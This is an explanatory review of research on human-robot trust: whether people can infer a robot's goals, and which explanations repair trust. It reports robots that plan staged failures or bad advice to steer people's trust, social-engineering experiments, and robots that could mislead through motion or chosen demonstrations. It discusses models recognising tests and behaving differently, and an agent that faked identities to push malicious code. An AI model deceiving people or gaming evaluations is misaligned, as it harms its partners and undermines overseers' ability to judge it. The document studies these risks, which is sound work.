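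Deliberately failing with three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, while a bad attempt at the glass loses 7.8, so the failures are worthwhile if they make the person about 12 percentage points more likely to step in. These deliberate failures appear only in computed plans. The robot never dropped anything in the experiments with people.

Chen and colleagues assume that the person and the robot share an objective and that people won't expect the robot to deceive them on purpose. Their plan relies on the second assumption, since deliberately dropping a bottle lowers trust only if the person takes it for a real mistake. The person ends up with a fairly accurate idea of what will happen to the glass, but through a false belief about the bottles. The robot arm couldn't speak, and one that could say "I usually drop glasses" might not need to drop bottles.

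### When low trust is useful to the robot

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a stranger result in a simulated search much like Bhat and Shi's. A robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises its human partner whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. They represent her trust with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and she follows the advice with probability α / (α + β). Good advice adds 10 to α and bad advice adds 20 to β, because failures affect trust more than successes do.

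The robot learns to give honest advice if it expects her to use her own judgement when she doesn't follow it, but it learns to manipulate her if it expects her to do the opposite of what it says. In the second case, very low trust gives the robot as much control over her as very high trust. At a trust level of 0.2, she would do the opposite 80% of the time, so a robot that wants her to wear the gear should tell her not to.

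The least useful level of trust for such a robot is 0.5, where she is as likely to follow its advice as not. Suppose both totals are 50. Good advice would raise her trust to 60/110, or about 0.55, while bad advice would lower it to 50/120, or about 0.42. Bad advice moves her trust further from 0.5, so the robot gives bad advice on purpose.

In simulations with accurate sensors and a starting trust of 0.33, the robot did well with this strategy only if its assumptions about people were correct. Scores are negative because every site uses up time or health.

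| What a distrustful person does | What the robot expects | Team score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | −768 | 0.22 |
| Uses her own judgement | The opposite | −809 | 0.22 |
| Uses her own judgement | Uses her own judgement | −711 | 0.48 |

The worrying case is the middle row, where the robot lowers her trust to gain a kind of control it never gets, and the team does worse than it would have with honest advice. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but their results are all simulated. It seems unlikely that many people would reliably do the opposite of what a robot told them when their health depended on it.

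Their remedy is to give the robot a bonus for advice that turns out to be right and so gains trust. The bonus starts at about 30 points, which is substantial when a threat takes 100 points of health from an unprotected person, and shrinks to about 0.04 at the last site. This mostly removes the manipulation early in the mission. Near the end, the robot manipulates the person again because the bonus is tiny and there is no future trust to protect. Like the bonus Kuipers added to the Prisoner's Dilemma, this one works only while it is large enough. When trust began low, honesty also lowered the score of the team with the contrary human from −768 to −833.

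Rewarding a robot for being trusted doesn't always solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues computed a plan for a robot that is rewarded only for trust and will probably drop the glass. The robot reaches for the glass first, partly because the person is most likely to step in at that point. When she does, she doesn't see the robot fail, so her trust stays high. Guo and colleagues avoid this by tying their bonus to correct advice.

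Losey and Sadigh's robot misleads a person because its objective differs from theirs, but Chen's and Guo's robots have the same task goals as their partners. Goal alignment therefore has to include how a robot is allowed to influence a person's beliefs. Otherwise, a robot whose goals for the wine glasses match its partner's exactly may still stage accidents. The system in *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) also plans over beliefs, but it tries to correct what the human and the robot each believe about the other's intentions and abilities. It raised both team performance and trust.

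### Following a robot into the smoke

A robot can only manipulate people who will go along with it, and the best-known evidence that people do comes from a mock fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some volunteers, made it enter the wrong room first and drive in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

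Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 participants in their main experiment followed the robot during the emergency, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people didn't leave the way they had entered. Some headed for the room even though furniture blocked it.

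All thirteen people followed the clumsy guide, but that is a small sample. Even if one person in five would have refused, there was about a 5% chance that none of the thirteen would. It is also unclear why they followed. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, and in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also considered that participants may have known they weren't in danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment.

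Wagner, one of the researchers, has since argued in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that nobody can assume such laboratory findings will carry over to a real emergency, when people are frightened and confused. Their fear and confusion could make them more or less obedient.

The guide robot was incompetent rather than selfish, so the study mainly concerns trust in competence. It is also relevant to goals because following directions means accepting information. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues point out in *Overtrusting robots* that trusting information partly requires trusting the intentions of whoever sends it, while trusting a robot's physical abilities does not. A person who follows a robot's arm down a smoky corridor has no time to consider whose interests its directions serve.

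Their review also recounts an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a faulty robot made odd requests. Participants carried out most of them, even when this damaged property or leaked information. They rated the faulty robot less reliable and trustworthy, but were no less willing to do what it asked. Lowering someone's opinion of a robot may therefore not be enough to stop them from obeying it.

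### A treasure hunt with a bet at the end

In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) set out to exploit people's trust in a robot. They used social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or doing things that may harm them, and followed a model of how human con artists work. The robot was iCub, a child-sized humanoid. It first chatted with each participant and asked for the sort of private information that social engineers collect. It then helped with a treasure hunt, and finally tried to get participants to gamble their winnings.

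In the game described in *Expectations Vs. Reality* (Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues, 2021), each of the 61 participants had 20 minutes to find five eggs hidden in a room, for a prize of €7.50. They could touch the robot's torso to get a hint, and the hints were always reliable. When someone found all five eggs, the robot unexpectedly announced that there was a sixth and offered a bet. Participants would double their money if they found it and lose everything if they didn't. Everyone who found the first five took the bet.

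iCub gave honest help first and made the risky proposal last, which is the order a trickster would choose. People could not infer its goals from its accurate hints, just as they could not infer the warehouse robot's goals from its towel deliveries, because a robot that wanted them to lose their money would have given the same hints.

The players may not have given up much by taking the bet. In the 2021 follow-up, 15 people took the same bet and seven won. At that rate, the bet was worth €7.00 on average, only €0.50 less than the guaranteed €7.50. The robot also made its offer only to people who had found all five eggs. They had good reason to think they were skilled at finding eggs, and this may also have led them to accept. To learn how much their trust in the robot contributed, researchers would have to compare them with people who got the same offer from a printed card.

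The follow-up tested whether visible faults would lower trust in the robot. In games with 68 new participants, iCub garbled its speech, jerked to a halt while pointing and pretended to crash. The faults didn't significantly lower trust, and again everyone who found five eggs gambled. But only 22 of the 63 people in the analysis noticed all four faults. Players also went back to the robot for another hint less often than in the original game, so the faults may have changed their behaviour more than their opinions.

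In his doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, Aroyo describes an experiment with less ambiguous requests. A very human-like robot used its authority to make participants do socially inappropriate things. Most realised the requests were wrong but eventually obeyed anyway, while holding the robot morally responsible.

In the evacuation and treasure hunt studies, researchers scripted the robot's behavior. The robots in the models work out for themselves how to mislead, but mostly with simulated people. Losey and Sadigh's pole-balancing study comes closest to combining the two approaches. Its robot had an extra goal that its partners didn't know about, but it misled them by following a fixed rule. An experiment would give much better evidence of how far exploitation can go if the robot planned for its own reward in a way that caused real losses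 for people who could refuse it.

A software agent has already attempted something similar outside robotics. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an agent under test had invented several online identities to pressure an open-source project's maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

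## Whether people can find out what a robot's goals are

People can't observe a robot's goals directly, and robots with different goals often behave the same way, as the towel deliveries showed. This makes goals hard to infer even when a robot isn't misleading anyone.

### A thousand uninformative deliveries

Take an invented example. A hospital has a new courier robot, and a nurse knows that it has one of two objectives. A careful courier gives weight to the people around it, while a careless one counts only delivery time. Both take the shortest route through an empty corridor. The nurse starts with a 50% belief that hers is careful, and she updates it by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

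odds after = odds before × p(behaviour | careful) / p(behaviour | careless)

In an empty corridor both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and each successful delivery leaves the odds even. After a thousand deliveries, the nurse has excellent evidence that the courier can find its way around, but she still thinks there is a 50% chance that it is careful.

Then the courier meets a crowded corridor, and the nurse learns more about its goals from this one delivery than from the previous thousand. Suppose a careful courier takes a detour there 90% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time. A detour is nine times as likely from a careful courier, so if the nurse sees one, her belief that this courier is careful rises from 50% to 90%. If it pushes through the crowd instead, her belief falls to 10%.

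The result depends on how a careless robot would behave, which the nurse may not know. If crowds slow the robot down, a careless one might detour 60% of the time just to save time, and a detour would then raise her belief that the robot is considerate to only 60%. A better test would have people standing along the walls, with enough room for the robot to pass close to their feet at full speed. Being considerate would then slow the robot down, so a robot whose only goal is to save time would have no reason to do it.

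Passengers may not be able to tell a self-driving car's goals from routine driving. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that a car on an empty highway will keep to its lane and the speed limit however it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars. A passenger learns much more when the car has to merge and either cuts in front of another car or brakes and pulls in behind it.

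Some uncertainty about a robot's objective is harmless. If an engineer doubles every number in it, the robot makes the same choices. Uncertainty is dangerous when the possible objectives have led to the same choices so far but will lead to different ones later. The warehouse robot, for example, had learned a penalty of three points for a broken carton, and it behaved just as it would have with a penalty of ten until the mechanic fitted a better gripper.

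### Motion that shows where a robot is heading

A robot can also act in ways that make its goal easier to see. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines motion as predictable if it matches what an observer expects once she knows the goal, and legible if it lets her infer the goal quickly and confidently. The paper shows that these two properties can conflict. When two cups stand close together, an arm that reaches straight for the right-hand cup is predictable, but at first an observer can't tell which cup it is reaching for. Swinging the arm out to the right is less predictable, but it reveals the target earlier.

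Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, describe a planner that produces such movements. They assume that people expect robots to move efficiently, so an observer asks how much effort the movement so far would waste if the robot were after each cup. If both cups are equally likely at the start:

P(cup | movement so far) ∝ exp(−wasted effort)

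The wasted effort for a target is the effort spent so far, plus the least effort needed to reach the target from there, minus the least effort needed from the start. Suppose a straight reach wastes nothing if the target is the right-hand cup and 0.2 units if it is the left-hand one. The observer's belief that it is the right-hand cup is then 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%. If swinging out instead wastes 0.4 units for the right-hand cup and 1.1 for the left-hand one, the movement is less efficient either way, but her belief rises to 67%. The planner looks for a path that keeps her belief in the true target high, especially early on.

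Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online, some of whom stopped a video as soon as they knew which object the arm was reaching for. Legible motion scored an average of 6.75 for speed and accuracy, compared with 5.73 for predictable motion and 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of motion explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. In a further study, the benefit levelled off as the motion became more exaggerated, and people who watched the most exaggerated path were more inclined to think that neither object was the robot's goal.

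The method also worked with a real robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot that fetched a coloured cup while the person gathered the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. But they didn't finish the order significantly sooner or rate the robot as significantly more trustworthy.

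They also tried a planner that found any path without collisions, however roundabout. Some participants saw a purpose in its erratic movements. One thought the robot had "a mind of its own, along with its own agenda", and another said it had tricked them. The planner had no such agenda, so people can infer goals a robot doesn't have as well as miss the goals it has.

In all these studies, "goal" means the object the robot is reaching for. The packer can tell from legible motion that her robot is about to pick up the glassware, but not how much glass it would break to save a minute.

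### Examples chosen to reveal an objective

Huang, Held and their colleagues tried to teach people a car's priorities. They wrote its objective as a weighted sum of features, such as distance from other cars, acceleration and turning. Their program models a person who starts out unsure of the weights and updates her beliefs each time she sees the car drive. It then searches 21,216 simulated highway situations for those that would most strengthen her belief in the true weights.

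A perfect reasoner would need only one example, because any other weights would have produced a slightly different path in the situation the program picked. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried five models of an imperfect observer. The best model assumes that the observer rules out an objective only if it would have produced a visibly different path.

In a test of the models, 161 people watched the examples and then picked, from four options, the path they thought the car would take in new situations. People taught with the best model's examples did significantly better than those who saw the perfect reasoner's single example (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than those who saw a random selection (p = 0.23).

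One reason was that people generalised too far. Those who saw the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. They then did worse on the case they hadn't seen than people who had seen neither kind of merge. When Huang and colleagues made sure the examples covered every strategy, their method did beat random selection (p = 0.049). This is weak support, since they didn't correct for the number of hypotheses they tested.

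People did better when they had seen the relevant kind of choice, as in the courier's crowded corridor. The number of examples had almost no relationship with how well they did (r = 0.03).

### The situations where a choice matters

Suppose a passenger hears that a self-driving car has covered a million miles without an accident. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) observe that this record doesn't tell her which situations the car still can't handle. They propose showing her what the car does in "critical states", where its choice of action makes a large difference. They define a state as critical if the best action's value exceeds the average value of all actions by more than some threshold.

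For example, on an empty road a car might assign values of 10, 10 and 9.7 to braking, holding its speed and accelerating. The average is 9.9, so the gap between the highest value and the average is only 0.1. If the vehicle ahead slams on its brakes, the values might be 10, −50 and −80. The average falls to −40 and the gap grows to 50, so the state is critical.

The robot learns these values from its own reward, so its critical states also show which outcomes count as serious losses under its objective. A warehouse robot with no penalty for breakages would not treat a sharp corner as critical just because it was carrying glass.

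Huang and colleagues tested the method with two driving programs that had similar crash rates, about once in 700 time steps and once in 640. The second program had less training and failed in some simple traffic. Sixty people saw each program's ten critical states, a minute of its driving, or its behaviour in random states, then said when they would take control. Only those who had seen the critical states took control significantly more often from the worse program (p = 0.001). They also said they trusted the better program more, but that difference was not significant.

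This is good evidence that a few well-chosen situations can reveal more than a summary of performance. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the two programs differed in how long they had trained rather than in what their designers rewarded. A missing critical state can mean either that the robot hasn't learned about a danger or that its objective gives the danger no weight.

People are also bad at noticing what is missing. In an earlier test with the video game Pong, 72 people saw different sets of critical states. They trusted a program much less if it made a wrong move in one of them, but leaving out an important state didn't significantly lower their trust. If a robot were indifferent to broken glass, the situations where glass could break would be missing from its critical states. The packer might notice this more easily if she could compare a list of the situations that matter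 to her with a list of those that are critical for the robot.

### Two tests of whether a person has understood

The pole-balancing study showed that asking people whether they understand a robot is a poor test of these methods. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which the explanations that users considered good did not necessarily help them predict what a system would do.

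Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, who study human–robot teams, distinguish two better tests of whether a person understands a robot's objective. Feature alignment is how well the person knows which features the objective includes and how much weight it gives each one. Policy alignment is how well the person's understanding of the objective leads to the choices it favours. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, describes their approach as coordinating objective functions.

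A person can predict a robot's actions correctly while misjudging its objective. Suppose the courier's objective subtracts one point for each second of delay and 20 for brushing past someone, but the nurse thinks the second penalty is 12. If a detour takes 10 seconds, she correctly predicts that the courier will take it. Her policy alignment is perfect in that corridor, even though she is badly wrong about the penalty. If the detour takes 15 seconds, the courier still takes it, but she expects it to brush past the person instead.

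Another nurse might estimate the penalty at 19, which is nearly right, and still make a wrong prediction about a detour of 19.5 seconds. Her mistake hardly matters, because the two routes differ by only half a point in the robot's scoring. A good policy test should therefore measure how serious each wrong prediction is as well as how many there are.

The path-picking test in the driving study is close to a test of policy alignment. Huang and Held's team say that users don't need to be able to write down the car's objective. Such tests are practical, but they cover only the situations someone thought to include. Knowing the features and weights is more useful when the robot encounters a new situation.

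"Alignment" in both terms means that a person's beliefs about the robot's objective are correct, not that she likes the objective. A packer who knows that her robot has no penalty for broken glass understands its objective, and that knowledge gives her a strong reason not to trust its goals.

### Robots that choose what people see

The demonstrations are much less useful if the robot chooses its actions to mislead. People watching it would be like Losey and Sadigh's trusting human, who interprets the robot's actions as if they were not meant to influence her.

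Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, used the same mathematics to plan motion that reveals a robot's goal and motion that misleads observers about it. If a robot can predict which movement will make an observer think it is reaching for the right-hand cup, it can make that movement on its way to the left-hand one.

A robot that chooses which examples of its behaviour people see can easily mislead them. An aggressive car could show only situations in which braking is best even by its own objective. Each example would be genuine, but people who saw no others would probably conclude that the car always brakes, just as people have overgeneralised from honestly chosen examples. Someone other than the robot, and preferably other than its maker, should therefore choose the situations.

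Critical states are harder to fake if engineers compute them from the values that the robot uses to select its actions, because distorting those values would also distort its behaviour. But if users only watch the robot in situations that it can recognise as demonstrations, it could behave differently there than it does elsewhere.

People can also ask the robot about its goals. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), a simulated warehouse robot explains its plan to an operator who meets it in a corridor. However, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that explanations generated by language models can be convincing without reflecting the system's reasoning.

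### Tests that a machine recognises

A machine can behave differently in a test only if it can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that a model's awareness of being evaluated rose during training. This makes improved test results harder to interpret. If a retrained courier robot goes around people in nine out of ten test runs, up from six, it may have become more careful or better at recognising tests.

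The courier example shows how much this matters. Keep the nurse's 50% belief that the robot is careful, but suppose that half of all careless couriers recognise tests and imitate a careful one. The other half behave as before. Her belief should then be:

| What the nurse sees | If no careless courier pretends | If half of them pretend |
|---|---|---|
| One detour in a test | 90% | 64% |
| Two detours in tests | 99% | 66% |
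| Any number of detours in tests | Approaches 100% | Never above 67% |
| One push through the crowd in a test | 10% | 17% |
| One detour the robot can't recognise as a test | 90% | 90% |

Repeated tests soon rule out courier robots that are openly careless, but no number of tests can separate careful robots from those that only pretend to be careful. Tests are still useful because bad behaviour is strong evidence that a robot is careless.

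A model can recognise a test without being deceptive, since it may behave exactly as it would have done anyway. The finding also concerns software, and a simple courier robot with a hand-written route planner cannot recognise a test. But a robot that took its decisions from a more capable model might notice that the "patients" were dummies or that engineers with tablets stood at every corner. The hospital could reduce this risk by using recordings of ordinary busy shifts, provided the robot doesn't behave differently in front of cameras.

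### How much to trust the evidence

The less likely a robot with the wrong goals would be to behave in a certain way, the more that behaviour should raise people's trust in a robot's goals. Routine success usually shouldn't raise it at all, but trust should rise a lot when a robot gives something up to help someone else, if it didn't select the situation and couldn't recognise it as a test.

Each further choice should add less evidence about the courier's goals if it resembles the last. The 99% figure after two detours assumes the detours are independent evidence. If both happened in the same corridor, a fault in the courier's map could explain them equally well, and the second would add almost nothing. A detour around a crowd and a long wait behind a patient on crutches would be more convincing together.

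If engineers wrote a robot's objective by hand, reading it can be better evidence of the robot's goals than any demonstration, as long as the robot really runs on that objective. If the maker lets an independent engineer check the penalty for brushing past people, the engineer could learn in an afternoon what the nurse might not learn from watching the robot for a year. If the robot learned its objective, there may be no penalty written down to check, and the engineer would have to look for situations in which the likely objectives would lead the robot to act differently.

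People can draw sensible conclusions from a robot's informative choices, as most of Xie and colleagues' players did about their drone's attitude to risk. How sure a person needs to be depends on what is at stake. Being 90% sure that the courier is careful still leaves a one in ten chance that it is careless, which may be acceptable in a stockroom. On a ward where a knock could break a patient's hip, the hospital should collect more evidence or limit the courier's speed.

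## Which explanations make a disputed robot decision acceptable

A nurse who dislikes something her courier robot has done can ask for its reasons instead of working them out by watching it. Suppose it takes 12 minutes to bring a patient's painkillers from the pharmacy when she expected it to take three. She may lack a fact, for example that the usual corridor was closed and the courier took the fastest route still open. The courier may have made a mistake, such as reading an open fire door as shut. Or she and the courier may weigh values differently, for example if it was also carrying blood for a patient on the surgical ward and chose to deliver the blood first.

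A mistake isn't strictly a disputed decision, because the courier didn't mean to waste nine minutes. But the nurse sees only that the painkillers are late, so she can't tell which of these objections she has until she gets an explanation. An explanation that settles one objection can be useless for another. For example, an apology for a bad sensor doesn't help if the courier deliberately put the blood first, nor does a speech about saving lives if a corridor was closed.

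### When the person lacks a fact

A good plan can look foolish to someone with outdated information. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) treats explanation as a way to correct such misunderstandings. The robot plans with a model of the situation, and the person has her own idea of what that model contains. She objects when another plan looks better in her version. The robot then corrects her version until its own plan comes out best, a process called model reconciliation.

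In symbols, let C(π, H) be what plan π costs in the person's model H. An explanation E is complete if, once she adds it to her model, the robot's plan π* costs no more than any other:

C(π*, H + E) ≤ C(π, H + E) for every plan π

Suppose the nurse thinks that the main corridor takes three minutes and the courtyard six, and that building work has blocked the basement. Since she last looked, cleaners have closed the corridor, a porter has locked the courtyard, builders have reopened the basement, and a lift near the canteen has broken down. The courier knows all this and takes the basement, which needs 12 minutes. It has several ways to explain itself:

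- It could list all four changes, though the lift has nothing to do with her delivery.
- It could mention only what affects the route it took, which is that the basement is open. She would then know that the route was possible, but not why the courier preferred it to the corridor.
- It could give the smallest set of changes that makes its route the best one on her map: the corridor, the courtyard and the basement. If it left out the courtyard, she would ask why it hadn't taken the six-minute route.

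Chakraborti and colleagues call the last of these a minimally complete explanation. It can sometimes be even shorter. A nurse who saw the courier come up from the basement can work out that the basement is open, so if she asks only why it didn't use the courtyard, the courier only needs to tell her about the locked door.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether people explain plans this way themselves by having 22 people play the robot in a simulated search of a collapsed building. The participants justified their routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Most marked every difference when they had no limit, but gave minimally complete explanations when asked to use as little information as possible. Participants were more confident that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words.

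Another 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available or merely workable. Those who asked for explanations mostly judged correctly, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The evidence about trust is weak because nobody worked with a robot that gave no explanations, and because all the robot's plans worked, which could have raised trust by itself.

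A robot can avoid explaining by doing what the person expects, but this can make its plans less efficient. On these maps, the robot's best plans had an average plan cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that already looked best to the person needed no corrections but had a plan cost of 16, almost three times as high. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

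Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, provide a better test of whether a missing fact affects trust. They had 82 people follow a robot through a simulated military mission. Everyone had learned a route that crossed a river by a bridge. During the mission, the robot turned off early because the river had dried up, which people couldn't yet see. Half the participants heard regular updates, including the reason for the turn, and the other half heard nothing.

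Just after the turn, people who had heard the reason rated the robot 1.2 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale than people whose robot had stayed silent. Trust in the silent robot had dropped, while trust in the robot that gave the reason had held steady. The reason itself probably made the difference, rather than how much the robot talked. The same robot had also given updates during training, and people trusted it no more than the silent one then.

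Half of the participants then learned that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed. Failure lowered trust whether or not the robot had explained itself, and an explanation did not significantly reduce the drop. Trust did not differ significantly between people whose robot had explained itself and failed and those whose robot had said nothing and succeeded.

The explanation raised ratings of the robot's ability and integrity but had no significant effect on ratings of its benevolence. This makes sense, because learning that a river has dried up doesn't show whose interests the robot puts first. The benevolence ratings call for some caution, because the groups that would later hear of success or failure already differed on them before the robot left the route.

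### When the robot made a mistake

If the courier misread the fire door, its map was wrong, and no correction to the nurse's accurate map would make its route the best one. She needs to hear what failed and, preferably, that somebody has fixed it.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared an explanation of this kind with an explanation of a deliberate choice. In the study, 44 students acted as scouts on two simulated missions, searching for enemy troops as quickly and thoroughly as possible. A partner who could detect explosives led the way. The partner was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half.

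On each mission an explosion went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but doing no harm. After one explosion, the partner admitted that it had failed to advise the student correctly and blamed a sensor too weak to detect the explosive. After the other, it said that it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger.

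Students rated the partner on a five-point scale before the explosion, after it, and again after the explanation:

| | Before | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error:** ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Choice:** ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

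After the partner explained its error, trust in its benevolence and integrity returned almost exactly to their original levels. Trust in its ability recovered less than half of what it had lost.

Surprisingly, perceived ability improved after the partner admitted that its sensor was inadequate. Kox and colleagues suggest that the admission may have worked as an apology, or shown that the partner understood what had gone wrong. Some students also seemed to treat the sensor as separate from the partner. One wrote that the human partner had trusted his device, and another that the robot based its decisions on what its sensors detected.

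Some of the recovery may not have come from the explanation, because every student received one and walked on for a while without another explosion before giving the last ratings. The comparison between error and choice is more reliable because time passed in both missions.

The explanation also did not improve the weak sensor. A nurse who hears that her courier misread a door should want to know whether it will misread the same door tomorrow. In *REX* (2024), a study of how robots should repair and explain their failures, people rated their trust and satisfaction higher when the robot explained the reasoning behind the problem and the repair than when it named only the type of problem. For the courier, "I misread the fire door, and a technician has replaced the camera" is therefore likely to work better than "navigation error".

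### When they weigh values differently

Now suppose the corridor was open and the sensors worked, but the courier took the blood first. The blood was for a stable patient, but a short delay carried a small risk of serious harm to that patient. The nurse's patient was in severe pain. Whichever delivery came second would arrive nine minutes later.

The courier's objective subtracts five points for each minute that the blood is late and two for each minute that the painkillers are late. Delaying the blood by nine minutes would lose 45 points and delaying the painkillers by the same time would lose 18, so the courier delivers the blood first. The nurse accepts every fact about the two patients that the courier used, but she would subtract three points a minute for the blood and four for the painkillers. With her weights, delaying the blood loses 27 points and delaying the painkillers loses 36,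 so the painkillers should have gone first.

Model reconciliation can still help the nurse understand the courier's decision. Chakraborti and colleagues count goals as part of a robot's model, although they tested only differences between maps. If the courier told her its two penalties, she would see that its choice was the best one by its own objective, but that wouldn't give her a reason to share the objective.

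The courier could answer her in three ways:

| Type of answer | What the courier could say |
|---|---|
| **Bare report** | "I took blood to the surgical ward and then came here." |
| **Causal explanation** | "My settings rank blood above painkillers, so I went to the surgical ward first." |
| **Justification** | "I took the blood first because preventing a possible death matters more than relieving pain sooner. Your patient was in pain for nine minutes longer because of that." |

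With the bare report, the nurse can rule out a closed corridor or a misread door as the reason, but she still has to guess why the surgical ward came first. The causal explanation lets her predict that the courier robot will do the same next time, but she doesn't learn whether the ranking protects patients or exists only because the surgeons complained the most.

The justification names the value that the choice served, which gives her something specific to accept or dispute. She may decide that the courier was right, or agree that preventing deaths comes first but say that this patient was never in much danger. Or she may think that certain, severe pain outweighs a small risk. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which are the considerations that moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A causal explanation gives a motivating reason, while a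 justification is meant to give a normative one. Whether the courier acted for the reason it states is a separate problem.

A justification would be the wrong answer to the nurse's other possible objections. If the corridor was closed, she only needed to know that, and "patient safety comes first" would sound evasive. If the courier misread the fire door, the delay served no value, and any justification would be false.

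### A robot that wouldn't shoplift

Robots can generate justifications from the rules they follow. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical robot that is sent to buy glasses and a watch but has enough money for only one. It has a rule to bring back everything its owner wants and a more important rule against leaving the shop with anything it hasn't paid for. It buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

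The program answers a "why" question by looking for a different course of action and comparing the rules that each would break. If nothing else was possible, the robot says so. If the owner asks why it didn't bring everything, it replies that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. The owner can ask which rule, and how the alternative would have been worse. The robot answers that stealing the glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. It also admits that it broke the rule about bringing everything when the owner asks.

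The program uses weights to trade off rules with the same priority, but it never sacrifices a higher-priority rule for a lower one. With weights of five for the blood and two for the painkillers, the courier would let the blood wait one extra minute if that got the painkillers to the nurse's patient more than two and a half minutes sooner. If blood had strict priority, the patient could wait all night to get the blood delivered one minute sooner. A justification that mentions only "preventing a possible death" fits both policies, so the nurse should also ask how long the courier would let someone suffer for that purpose.

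Kasenberg and colleagues showed 89 people written conversations with the shopping robot. Some read the full answers, some read vague ones (for example, that the alternative would have broken more important rules), and some read clumsy translations of the program's logic. People who read the full answers said they understood the robot's decisions better than the other two groups did. They also trusted the robot more than readers of the clumsy translations did to follow norms in a principled way (p = 0.004), but the difference in trust between full and vague answers fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060).

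The experiment therefore gives good evidence that naming the rules helps people feel they understand a robot, and weaker evidence that doing so makes them trust it. It is also a weak test of moral disagreement. Few people think a robot should steal a watch for its owner, so most readers probably agreed with the decision before they saw the reason.

### Justifying a choice that people think is wrong

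*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on robots that must break one norm to follow another, so some people will disapprove whatever the robot does. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did. They worked even for people who directly disagreed with the robot's decision, and the result held up when the researchers repeated and extended the experiment.

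The large sample makes the result unlikely to be a fluke, but it doesn't show that the benefit was large. An experiment with 1,200 people in two equal groups will usually detect a difference as small as 0.16 standard deviations. Nobody would notice a benefit that small in a single conversation on a ward.

The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the specific act while appreciating its general ability to make trustworthy decisions. The nurse might think that the courier was wrong to keep her patient waiting and still be relieved to find that it recognised the pain as a harm and had a serious reason for accepting it.

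"Competence to make trustworthy decisions" combines the robot's skill with its goals, which she should judge separately. A good justification shows that the robot has the skill to notice when a choice involves a moral conflict. Whether it ranks the values as she would depends on its goals. A robot could notice every conflict, describe each one fairly, and still rank her patients' pain lower than she would.

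### Why the students lost faith in their partner

Kox and Hennekens's experiment with the explosives seems to point the other way. After the partner explained that it had chosen the faster route, students rated its ability slightly higher and its integrity about the same, but their ratings of its benevolence fell by another half point, to 2.7. The benevolence rating after the explanation of an error was 3.8. That gap is more than one standard deviation, and every student heard both explanations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance despite the small sample.

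The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. The experiments on justifications compared ways of explaining a choice, while Kox and colleagues compared an explanation of a choice with an explanation of an error. A justification could easily be the best thing to say about a deliberate choice and still do less for trust than "my sensor failed", which gives the listener no reason to doubt the partner's goodwill. This fits Khavas and colleagues' finding that robots lose more trust through moral violations than through poor performance.

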